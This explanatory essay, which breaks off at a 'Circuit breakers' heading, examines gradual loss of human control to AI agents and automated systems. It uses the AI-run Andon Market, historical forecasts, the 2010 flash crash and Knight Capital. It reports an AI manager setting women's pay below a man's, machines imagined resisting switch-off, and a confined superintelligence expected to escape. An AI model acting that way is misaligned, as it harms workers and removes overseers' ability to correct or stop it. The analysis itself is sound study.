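# Machine intelligence, ubiquitous connectivity and the threat to human economic and social primacy

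## What the threat is said to be

Some writers expect faster computers, wider networks and machine intelligence to together end people's control of the economy and society. Machine intelligence here means software that performs tasks for which a person would need perception, judgement or reasoning. These writers expect the change to happen without an uprising, as firms, governments and households hand over one decision after another, each time for reasons that look sensible, until people mostly follow the software and can no longer take the decisions back. The worry is older than the electronic computer. Since April 2026, anyone in San Francisco has been able to visit a small example of what it describes.

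### A shop with a software manager

Andon Market sells books, candles, prints and branded clothing on Union Street. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses software tools as well as answering. Luna runs on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that the startup Andon Labs leased the premises for three years and gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Luna's task was to open a shop there and run it profitably. It chose the stock, set the prices and hours, commissioned a muralist and hired the staff. It also handles the banking, bookkeeping, purchasing and shift plans, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Customers buy things by picking up a phone and talking to it. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run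 store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that one customer tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie without success.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post by Luna that appeared 13 days after the shop opened, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. That week it had approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals with local artists and changes to the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, it turned to "the Board", its name for the people above it. A language model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, though, and the legal position suggests that Andon Labs is in charge. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that the lab owns the shop outright through a subsidiary. The lab also employs the workers, guarantees their pay, and runs a second program that compares Luna's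 behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule.

The shop's first dismissal, in the summer of 2026, shows how complicated the answer can be. An employee had come late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, but the policy had dropped out of the model's working memory, and the employee had received only warnings and extra training. Then someone at Andon Labs told the agent to look up its rules. The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which draws on TIME's reading of the logs, reports that Luna recommended a formal warning. The staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place, and asked whether this was really the right fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, conceded that the question was leading. Luna recommended parting ways only after that question,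 and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

So a person steered the firing, but the agent seems to have decided smaller matters itself. The magazine Success reports that the agent rewrote the staff handbook after reviewing security footage of an employee looking at a phone in a slow hour, and that it set the women's pay $2 an hour below the man's.

### The scenario in plain words

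The scenario is roughly what would happen if the shop made money, its neighbours had to copy it to keep up, and its suppliers, bank and landlord had software managers too. Nobody attacks anyone. The systems get faster, can act on more things and make fewer mistakes, until a person who overrules them usually makes matters worse.

Growth in compute and ubiquitous connectivity drives the threat. Compute is the available computing capacity, measured in operations per second (flops). More compute lets a program answer sooner and lets more copies of it run at once. Ubiquitous connectivity means that people, machines and objects are almost always joined to a network. The network includes connected objects, which are everyday things with sensors, software and a network link, such as locks, cars and thermostats. Together they form the Internet of Things. Connectivity lets a clever program do more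 than advise the person using it. If it is connected to a bank account and a few thousand door locks, it can make or refuse payments and lock or unlock doors.

Connection alone does not give a program authority, however. Somebody has to grant it through delegation, which means letting a machine decide and not only advise. At Andon Market, Luna decides the price of a candle but only advised on the dismissal, which people decided.

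The threat is to human primacy, the state in which people, not machines, direct resources and make the decisions that shape society. Its opposite is subordination, in which people both have to adapt to what automated systems do and cannot in practice redirect or stop them. Luna's employees adapt to its schedule and handbook, but Andon Labs could switch the agent off, so the shop is not a case of subordination. It would become one if the lab's survival depended on the shop, every rival ran the same way, and no person at the lab still knew how to order stock. Some researchers call the shift towards subordination gradual disempowerment.

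### Three losses that people confuse

People arguing about AI tend to conflate losing a job, losing an income and losing the power to decide, but one can happen without the others. A pensioner has no job but has an income and a vote. A farm owner who leaves every decision to software may still grow rich. The staff of Andon Market do physical work for guaranteed pay, but Petersson describes businesses of this kind as having zero human "decision-makers", Fortune (2026) reports.

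The difference matters for remedies. A government could answer mass unemployment with a generous payment to every citizen, which would repair the second loss but not the first or third. Spending gives people some power to decide, since it steers what firms produce, but that power is limited. A customer at Andon Market can refuse the $75 hoodie but can do little about the rule that set its price, and a citizen living on a state payment depends on whoever sets the payment. The three losses also worsen one another, because workers can bargain over how a workplace is run only if their employer needs them. Still, the scenario is chiefly about the third loss, so someone could accept every optimistic forecast about wages and still find it plausible.

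### Neither a coup nor a crime

Sudden takeover is one of two other fears about AI that are easily confused with the gradual scenario. In a takeover, an AI system with goals hostile or indifferent to people seizes control by force or deceit. This requires a system with goals its makers did not intend and a moment at which it gains control. The gradual scenario requires neither, and every system in it may do more or less what its owner asked.

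Harm could arise without hostility. Petersson told reporters that more ruthless models had earned more in the lab's tests, according to etailment. Luna was lenient with latecomers and lost money. An owner who replaces it with the more profitable model gives the staff a harsher boss without wishing them ill, and so does the next owner. Competition favours harsh behaviour even if no person or machine wants the result.

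The other fear is misuse, in which criminals use AI to steal or governments use it to watch and punish people. Stopping the people responsible would end that harm, but in the gradual scenario there is often nobody to arrest. The threats do overlap, since a country that already runs on software it cannot switch off would be easier to take over and to spy on. But measures against criminals do nothing when a landlord's software raises the rent because every other landlord's software has.

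### Rule by machines or by their owners

A harder question is who rules in this scenario. If software sets the prices, hires the staff and refuses the discount, one observer will see machines ruling people, while another will see a few people ruling the rest through machines they own. Andon Market fits both descriptions. Its software makes dozens of decisions a day that no person approves first, which supports the first reading. The evidence for the second is the lease, the employment contracts, the leading question before the dismissal, and the roughly $20,000 that Andon Labs owes Anthropic for running the model, which is about as much as the shop has taken in.

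A workable test of who is in charge is whether the owner could change the system's behaviour if she wanted to. If she can afford to change it, she is in charge, and saying that the machines are hides her responsibility. If changing it would bankrupt her, or she no longer understands the system well enough to try, then she too follows it, however much she earns. Andon Labs easily passes this test because its shop is an experiment. The floor manager told Axios that the shop's backers would cover rent and running costs for three years, without pressure to turn a profit. A retailer with thin margins and a dozen automated competitors might not pass.

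Under owner rule, humans keep their primacy in a formal sense because people still direct the resources. But very few people do, and most of the population may not notice any difference from rule by machines. The difference matters greatly for policy. Taxes, competition law and wider share ownership are responses to owner rule, but they do little if the owners themselves have lost control. In that case, people need systems they can inspect, override and replace. Many writers on the subject never make clear which of the two they fear, and they often cite evidence for one to support the other.

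### Where AI and networks stand in December 2026

AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and more than a billion people use AI. Industry has also begun to give agents physical work. IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, reports that the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi uses them to monitor and maintain 30,000 industrial assets, but that most industrial uses of agents are still at an early stage. Agents have done much worse at running a small business for months. Andon Market's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. The same lab put a Google Gemini agent in charge of a café in Stockholm, and within about a month the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent over $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful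 of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson, a member of the lab's technical staff, said the agent repeated orders when the old ones fell outside its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The vanished attendance policy in San Francisco looks like a similar failure. Both businesses opened on models from the spring of 2026, so their results may be a poor guide to what the next models can do.

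Connected objects already outnumber people by more than two to one. Transforma Insights (2026), in *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025*, counted 21 billion active devices at the end of 2025, close to IoT Analytics' total of 21.1 billion, and forecast 48 billion for 2035. Consumer devices make up almost 60 per cent of Transforma's current total. By 2035 the firm expects one of the largest groups to be equipment for managing stock, above all electronic shelf labels, which let a program like Luna change a price without sending anyone to the shelf. Saunders and Kasujee (2026), in *IoT forecast*, expect only 8.4 billion connections by 2034. The forecasts probably differ because the firms count different kinds of connection. Around four fifths of Transforma's devices use short-range links such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and without them its figure for 2035 would be about ten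 billion.

IoT Analytics estimates that fewer than one in a hundred of these objects has its own AI hardware, so any AI that a doorbell uses usually runs in a data centre owned by someone else.

People are less thoroughly connected than things. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, 76 per cent of the world, use the internet and 2 billion remain offline. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports the agency's finding that 93 per cent of people in high-income countries are online, against 32 per cent in low-income ones. 5G networks reach 86 per cent of people in high-income countries and 4 per cent in low-income ones. Ubiquitous connectivity is thus a fair description of rich countries but not of the rest. Being offline protects people only partially, since a farmer without a phone may still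 have to sell at a price set by software elsewhere.

### The steps that must hold

The full scenario requires every step in a chain to hold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of eight steps had an 85 per cent chance of holding if the earlier ones had held. The full scenario would then have about a 27 per cent chance of coming true (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). The probabilities are conditional because better AI makes nearly all the steps more likely at once, so they tend to hold or fail together. A sceptic who estimated each step's probability separately and multiplied them as if the steps were independent would get too low a number. Partial versions need fewer steps. For example, machines could take over a single trade if just the first three steps held.

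1. Machine intelligence becomes good enough to run a business or a public service for months without rescue, and cheap enough to be worth it. Andon Market so far fails on both counts.
2. It acts faster than people can follow, so that they review decisions after these have taken effect, if they review them at all.
3. Organisations delegate, and those that keep people in charge of decisions lose ground to those that do not.
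4. Production comes to need so little human work that workers can no longer win concessions by withholding it.
5. Machines buy from and sell to one another on such a scale that human customers stop steering what the economy makes.
6. Electricity, payments, transport and supply come to depend on their software so completely that nobody can run them by hand, and switching it off costs more than anyone will pay.
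7. Manufacturers and service providers keep control of the objects they have sold, which carries the same dependence into homes and cars.
8. Laws, elections and owners fail to win back the influence that people have lost, either because they act too late or because those who could act do well out of things as they are.

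## Early scenarios and how their forecasts have fared

Writers have forecast parts of this chain since the first electronic computers, and several gave dates. Most expected people to lose ground to distributed systems, such as a factory full of linked instruments, a worldwide computer network, or a landscape of objects that exchange data, rather than to a single rebellious machine.

### Wiener's automatic factory

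Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. His model case came from the Second World War, when aircraft were so fast that gunners needed a machine to work out where to aim. Engineers got used to sending messages to a machine instead of a person. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener expected factories to make the same change.

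In the factory Wiener described, a central computer would monitor the work through photoelectric cells, thermometers and thickness gauges, and control it through motors and clutches. The instruments would then measure the result so that the computer could correct its next order, a process engineers call feedback. People would start the process and handle the output, but Wiener thought computers already worked too fast for anyone to intervene in between. He did not expect cost to be an obstacle for long. The largest research machines cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he estimated that a factory controller in moderate production would cost a few thousand.

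Wiener expected the harm to come through wages. Steam engines had made muscle nearly worthless, and he thought the new machines would do the same to simple judgement, in offices as much as in factories. He called the automatic machine the economic equivalent of slave labour, and argued that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its economic conditions. He predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". He expected the new machines to arrive in ten to twenty years, or in less than five if the United States fought another major war.

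In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, imagined in *Le Monde* a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would gather data on markets and opinion and predict how the public would behave. A state that owned one would be the best-informed player in every game and could offer everyone else a choice between ruin and co-operation. Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to rule anybody, but he feared that some people would use it to control the rest. This puts him among those who expect rule by the machines' owners. He also warned that a machine able to learn need not decide as its makers would have, and that whoever hands it a choice is still responsible for the outcome. In his 1960 paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he added that people might understand what a fast machine was doing only long after their criticism had stopped mattering.

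### Networks that wake up

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the network scenario its best-known form. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) forecast the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He called this point the Singularity because older ways of predicting the future would fail there. He saw four routes to it: programmers might build an intelligent computer, biologists might improve the brain, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or a large computer network might "wake up" together with its users.

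The network route does not require anyone to set out to build a mind. Every improvement in finding and sharing information makes the people who use it a little more capable, and engineers make such improvements for ordinary commercial reasons, mostly without seeing them as steps towards anything larger. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence in this way would be much easier than building an artificial one from scratch, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems of human intelligence. People would be part of the superhuman entity, though no single person would need to direct it.

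Vinge also wrote in his 1993 essay that if networks reach far enough into embedded systems, the computers built into other equipment, by the time a superhuman intelligence appears, it may seem "as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". In that passage, the intelligence originates elsewhere, and the networks only explain why its effects would appear everywhere at once.

Vinge later gave networked objects a more central role. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity*, he distinguished an Internet scenario, in which humanity and its computers together become effective enough to count as a superhuman being, from a Digital Gaia scenario, which is defined without people and in which the network of embedded microprocessors becomes that effective. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), a set of notes for a talk, he called Digital Gaia a clear-cut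 and credible path. He described it as extreme ubiquity of networked sensors, logic and effectors (parts that act on the world), in free-standing devices, in all artefacts and in human bodies. The same notes contain a reason why people's share of such a system would shrink. The human side of the network stops at a few billion, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

An earlier talk, *Hardware Trends and Software Futures* (Vinge, 2005), describes how the objects would identify and locate themselves and communicate with their neighbours and, through them, the rest of the world. Nobody would then need to keep a separate database of parcels or cars, because the objects themselves would serve as one.

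The scenario doesn't explain how such a network would acquire anything like a purpose. A thermostat can send the temperature to a boiler for years without the two forming a plan. For Digital Gaia to direct resources, somebody would have to let software make decisions based on the sensor readings, and from then on the software and its authority would matter more than the number of sensors. That makes it a slower process than the awakening Vinge described in 1993, which he imagined taking days. In 2005 he distinguished a hard takeoff, over in hours or days, from a soft one lasting years. He linked the soft version to the distributed scenario and thought it might leave people time to plan.

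### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge argued that the work would continue even if every government in the world understood and deeply feared the danger, because the economic, military or even artistic advantage of each advance in automation is so large that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He reasoned similarly that safety rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than one without them, so competitors would favour the dangerous kind. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and using only their results. Vinge answered that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers, and so fitting a year of thinking into about half a minute of their time, would find a way out.

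The argument needs a rival who is able and willing to go ahead. It is strong for a technique that any good laboratory can copy, but weaker where only a handful of organisations can afford the work, since they can watch one another and reach an agreement. It also assumes that the unsafe version is more useful, which is often false in trade. A shopkeeper, for example, may well prefer a slightly less capable AI manager that never empties the bank account. Researchers have since built formal models of this kind of competition, which show how much the outcome depends on such assumptions. Vinge was less fatalistic than the argument sounds. He compared the Singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger, and held that people are free to set the starting conditions even if they cannot prevent it.

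In 2010 Vinge listed some mitigating factors. He noted that people and their enhancements are already in place, so they can keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. He thought long-term optimism might depend above all on the unit of natural selection in the new era, meaning the kind of thing that survives or dies out, but he did not claim to know what that would be. His last factor contradicts Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had argued that the future might not need people. Vinge wrote that living things depend on one another down to the cell, and that machines may never cure some of their deficiencies compared with life. Even machines that did should welcome ordinary humans, he wrote, because humans are "the all-purpose backup" in a disaster, which can happen to any being.

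People's usefulness as a backup for machines is a reason to expect them to survive, but a poor reason to expect them to keep their primacy, because nobody consults a backup while the main system is working. People can also serve as a backup only if some of them still know how to manage without the machines. Vinge noticed this difficulty in his 2005 talk, where he called the spread of near-identical chips into everything a possible single point of failure and suggested that society encourage hobbyists who build things without semiconductors.

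### Warwick on the profit in automating

In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued that machines will become more intelligent than people and that a takeover is then all but inevitable, even if no machine starts out hostile. His argument relied more on economic incentives than on machines awakening. In his account, firms automate because it is profitable, and armies give their weapons more autonomy because their enemies do. He expected some machines that can modify themselves to drift towards a will to survive, and thought those would be the most likely to resist being switched off.

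His reviewers mostly attacked the idea of a revolt. John Durant, in the *New Statesman*, objected to a passage where the chess computer Deep Blue deliberately lets Garry Kasparov win their 1996 series, and insisted that "we use the machines; they don't use us". Medvedev and Aldasheva, writing in *Human Physiology*, pointed out that people could turn other machines against rebellious ones. These are fair objections to a robot uprising, but they are much weaker against the economic half of the book, because a firm that automates to save money is using its machines just as Durant describes, and its competitors still have to respond.

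### Arthur's second economy

In *The second economy*, W. Brian Arthur (2011), an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, described a change he believed was already under way. His first example is an airport, where a passenger puts a card into a machine and gets a boarding pass three or four seconds later. In those seconds, computers belonging to several organisations exchange messages about the flight, the passenger's name and travel history, the choice of seat and the right to use the lounge, and begin adjusting the aircraft's weight distribution. Twenty years earlier, a clerk did this at a counter. At the port of Rotterdam, a gate that reads radio tags now does the work of people who once registered freight on clipboards and telephoned ahead.

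Arthur called all such processes the "second economy". It makes nothing tangible, but it runs a great deal of the physical economy, and people design it without being directly involved in running it. He called it intelligent in the modest sense that a biologist might call a bacterium intelligent for sensing glucose and swimming towards it. That sort of intelligence needs neither consciousness nor a central controller, and Arthur said that predicting the Singularity did not interest him. He worried about jobs, because the second economy would produce wealth without necessarily employing the people who need a share of it.

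Six years later, Arthur (2017) went further in *Where is technology taking the economy?*, arguing that firms no longer had to rely on the intelligence in their workers' heads because they could draw it from external algorithms. He had visited a Chinese company whose phone app recognises a shopper's voice, searches bank accounts, credit history and social media, and offers a loan within seconds. The app comes closer to a loss of human primacy than airport check-in machines do, because it takes over the loan officer's decision as well as routine clerical work.

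### The same network as good news

Many people welcomed the same connected systems. Borowicz (2014), in *Machines are taking control of the world, so why stop them?*, agreed with nearly everything the pessimists claim about delegation. He thought there would soon be too many devices exchanging too much data for people to manage one by one, so layers of machines would have to decide independently, with people at the top making the most important decisions. He expected smoother and safer traffic as a result, and he pointed to irrigation sensors that were saving the Californian city of Santa Clarita millions of gallons of water in a drought. In a guest post on Cisco's blog, the firm Mentat Innovations looked forward to early warnings of life-threatening illness that would put no extra burden on doctors. Both had a commercial interest, since Borowicz worked for the sensor company Estimote and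 Mentat was a partner of Cisco, but the benefits they describe are ordinary and quite believable.

In *2020 Computing* (2006), Vinge was cheerful about the Internet, which he called a creativity machine made of computers, the links between them and the people using them. The novelist David Brin, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), hoped that godlike descendants would consider their ancestors "pretty good for souped-up cavemen".

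The optimists and the pessimists disagree mainly about the top layer. Borowicz assumes that the people there will know which decisions are important. But if the layers below make choices because nobody has the capacity to follow them, the people at the top have to rely on those layers to learn what needs their attention. A good alarm system might solve this, and Borowicz's picture depends on having one.

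### The forecasts in December 2026

Wiener correctly predicted that factories would adopt computers with sensors and feedback, but the twenty years he allowed ended in the mid-1970s without the 1930s-scale unemployment he had expected. He judged his own forecasts more favorably. In a preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics*, his main technical book, he wrote that the social dangers had "risen well above the horizon", and in a later work he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural".

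One of Wiener's exemptions was the corner grocery, where he did not expect machines to replace human judgement. He thought a small business could not afford the capital cost, and that its work was so varied that almost every job would need a new program. The second reason no longer holds at Andon Market, which is more or less a corner shop, because the single model that manages it handles all the variety. The first still has some force because of what that model costs to run.

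Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He stood by that range in 2010, and it has four years left to run. *Deep Dive* (2023) takes his phrase "the next thirty years" to mean 2023, which would make the forecast wrong, but the wider range was his considered statement. By 2010 he defined superhuman intelligence as creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. AI systems already outdo most people at many intellectual tasks, but they still run small shops badly, so they do not yet meet that definition.

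Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, also listed the symptoms he would expect if the forecast were failing. Writing software would remain a job for software engineers, large automation projects would collapse spectacularly, and demand for better hardware would fall until manufacturers slowed down. AI agents can now finish a skilled programmer's day of work, which is evidence against the first symptom, and demand for advanced chips has soared, so anyone who thinks the Singularity is a fantasy needs to find other signs. Vinge's 2005 talk also fairly described how developers now build large AI models. He expected programming to become partly an exercise in training and teaching, for customers who could not specify what they wanted but were sure they would recognise it, and he expected the results to waste far more computing power than programmers did in 2005.

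His forecast about work has half come true. Automation has reached higher- and higher-level jobs, including programming and, at Andon Market, management. But the "true technological unemployment" he expected to follow is not visible in the United States, where unemployment is low by historical standards. Arthur's forecast of jobs "not to reappear" has fared similarly so far, since particular occupations have shrunk but total employment has not collapsed.

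Digital Gaia is furthest behind. In 2006 Vinge expected processing power to grow a thousandfold within 15 years (doubling every 18 months) and the number of connected devices to grow even faster, into the trillions. At the end of 2025, 21 billion were active, about a fiftieth of one trillion. Counting the passive radio tags on freight and clothing would narrow the gap, but those tags respond only when a reader scans them, and Vinge described objects that communicate more freely. Warwick's forecasts are hard to score. His publisher promised robots with the brain power of cats within five years and robots cleverer than people in ten to fifty. Don Braben had already complained in *New Scientist* that Warwick never clearly defined intelligence, and the longer forecast runs until 2047.

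Among the optimists, Borowicz got one forecast clearly right. He said that stupid machines were the ones to fear, and that people would struggle to decide whom to blame after a failure. The dismissal at Andon Market fits both parts of the forecast.

Arthur based his forecast on US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which had grown by 2.5 to 3 per cent a year since 1995. Studies he considered pretty good attributed 65 to 100 per cent of that growth to digitisation. He took 2.4 per cent a year as digitisation's contribution and assumed a constant labour force, so that output would grow at the same rate. At that rate an economy doubles in about 30 years (1.024³⁰ ≈ 2.04), so by 2025 digitisation would have added as much output as the entire economy produced in 1995. He expected digitisation to equal the physical economy in size only later, in "about two decades", or roughly 2031,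 and to overtake it within two to three decades.

Arthur's date of 2025 varies widely within his own input ranges. At the low end of both ranges, digitisation adds 1.6 per cent a year, and the second economy needs 43 years, until 2038, to match the 1995 economy. At the high end, it adds 3 per cent a year and the date is 2018. Arthur also made the result conditional on things continuing as they were, and by 2017 he was asking why the new digital possibilities were not producing high productivity figures. If, for illustration, the contribution had run at 2.4 per cent for ten years and at half that rate for the next twenty, the second economy would have reached only about 61 per cent of its target by 2025.

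He answered the puzzle by arguing that the statistics miss what matters. Email is free and replaces postage that people paid for, so measured output falls while people are better off. In the extreme case, an economy where machines provided everything free would have a GDP of zero. The argument is reasonable for email but much weaker for the airports, ports and banks in his 2011 essay, which charge for their services, so savings there ought to appear in the figures. By making it, he also gave up the measure he had used for the forecast, and he did not propose another.

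Even with a better yardstick, the calculation would show how much digital technology adds to output, but not who is in control. If route-planning software lets a lorry driver deliver a tenth more parcels, the extra deliveries count towards the second economy whether she is free to ignore the route or would lose her job for doing so.

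## When machines act faster than people can follow

In the second step of the chain, machines act so fast that their decisions take effect before people review them. Share trading has worked like this for years. In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of the US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), noted that trading now happened in microseconds, or millionths of a second. Regulators have also closely investigated trading's worst failures, so finance offers the best evidence on the effects of this speed gap.

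### Computing speed, latency and bandwidth

Computing speed is the number of operations a processor completes each second. Latency is the delay before a response arrives, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second. Improving one does not necessarily improve the others. Light in a glass fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal from a doorbell in Sydney takes at least 150 milliseconds to reach a data centre in Virginia and return. Faster chips or more bandwidth would not shorten that travel time.

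The speed gap depends on computing speed, which affects how long a program takes to reach a decision; latency, which affects how soon the decision takes effect; and bandwidth, which limits how many markets, cars or locks the program can handle at once.

The human counterpart of latency is reaction time. Most people need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they have to choose between buttons. In a quarter of a second, a signal in an optical fibre could travel 50,000 kilometres, more than the distance around the equator.

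### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the human counterpart of bandwidth is about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They reviewed decades of experiments and asked how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that make no difference to the task. A good typist manages 120 words a minute, which is ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Competitors in blindfolded Rubik's cube contests memorise the cube before they solve it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so each arrangement carries about 65 bits. One champion memorised the arrangement in 5.5 seconds,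 a rate of 11.8 bits per second.

Ten bits per second is a rough figure. Measured rates are about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits, 28 to 45 for reading English and up to 50 for recognising objects. Converted in the same way as the typist's speed, the reading figures equal roughly 340 to 540 words a minute, which is fast for anyone who has to judge what they read. For comparison, Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* puts a high-quality video stream at about 8 million bits per second.

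People also struggle to do two tasks at once. Zheng and Meister cite experiments in which people facing two competing tasks have to delay the second, and note that chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. A firm can run a thousand copies of a program to watch a thousand markets. It could hire a thousand people instead, but they could share what they saw only as fast as they could talk.

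Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink is meant to solve this bandwidth problem by connecting brains directly to computers. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) explains that extra electrodes might not help because the 10-bit figure describes how fast a person can form a distinction, select it and turn it into an outcome, which a faster connection need not speed up. If this is right, Vinge's close link between person and computer could make people better informed, but it would not let them check each of a machine's actions as it happens.

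The figure measures the pace of decisions, though, not their value. A jury may deliberate for a week and deliver a one-bit verdict. Someone supervising a machine doesn't need to match its data rate either, because "stop" is also one bit. Zheng and Meister expect engineers to rebuild the roads for faster machines once the last human driver retires, after which people should stay out of the way, just as snails should avoid the highway. That conclusion seems hasty to me, because people, unlike snails, can vote for a speed limit.

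### What a delay costs

What matters for control is how long the "stop" takes to arrive:

loss before intervention = loss rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for $10,000, and loses an average of 1 per cent on each, or $100,000 a second in total. An automatic halt after 2 seconds limits the loss to $200,000. If people take 5 minutes to halt it, the loss is $30 million, or 150 times as much. Their reaction time matters little here, because a quarter of a second adds only $25,000 to the loss, while an alarm that rings one minute earlier saves $6 million.

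The formula assumes that the loss rate is constant and that the intervention works. It also leaves out anything the firm loses after the halt, for example while selling shares it never meant to buy.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

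Markets were already nervous that day, partly about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company's algorithm aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size by the same company had taken more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

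The 9 per cent rule went wrong because high trading volume did not mean there were many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, quickly resold contracts to one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded some 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds. As volume rose, the algorithm sold faster. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

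At that moment, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. The fund's algorithm kept selling into the rising market until 2:51.

Individual shares recovered later, with most prices back to normal by 3:08. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told senators that the Dow Jones index, already down 3.9 per cent at 2:42, lost a further 573 points in five minutes.

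Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what is happening or for a committee to act. A rule the exchange had set beforehand stopped the trading. One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but Kirilenko and colleagues thought the pause useful enough to recommend more short pauses, each with an orderly reopening.

Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, and that they also impose a cost on ordinary days. Just before a price moves, the fast firms take the last contracts on offer at the old price, so slower traders have to pay the new one. The smallest price step is only $12.50 a contract, but market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, respond by holding fewer contracts. This leaves the market less able to absorb a large sale. The researchers could not measure the cost directly because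 the CFTC had shut off academic access to the data, so they inferred the mechanism from trading patterns.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

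Knight had written new code for its router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that tracked those shares and did not test Power Peg again.

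When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders for customer requests that other systems had already recorded as complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The eventual loss averaged about $170,000 for each second of those 45 minutes, somewhat more than in the invented example above.

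From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these as alarms and staff did not usually read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up. They seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do. The account where the shares were piling up held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the shares came from. The monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too, which raised the loss rate in the formula.

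Nobody could have checked the trades individually. Knight was making about 1,500 a second, and even if each needed only a one-bit verdict, checking them would have fully occupied 150 people, each working at 10 bits per second. But one limit that could block orders would have been enough. Knight had set a $2 million ceiling for the account but had not connected it to anything that could block them. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that ceiling in under a second. Knight knew how to build an automatic control, because another part of the firm already had an automatic shutdown for some of its trading strategies.

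Knight paid a $12 million penalty. SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule of 2010, which requires brokers to have controls that block orders beyond preset limits.

### Circuit breakers

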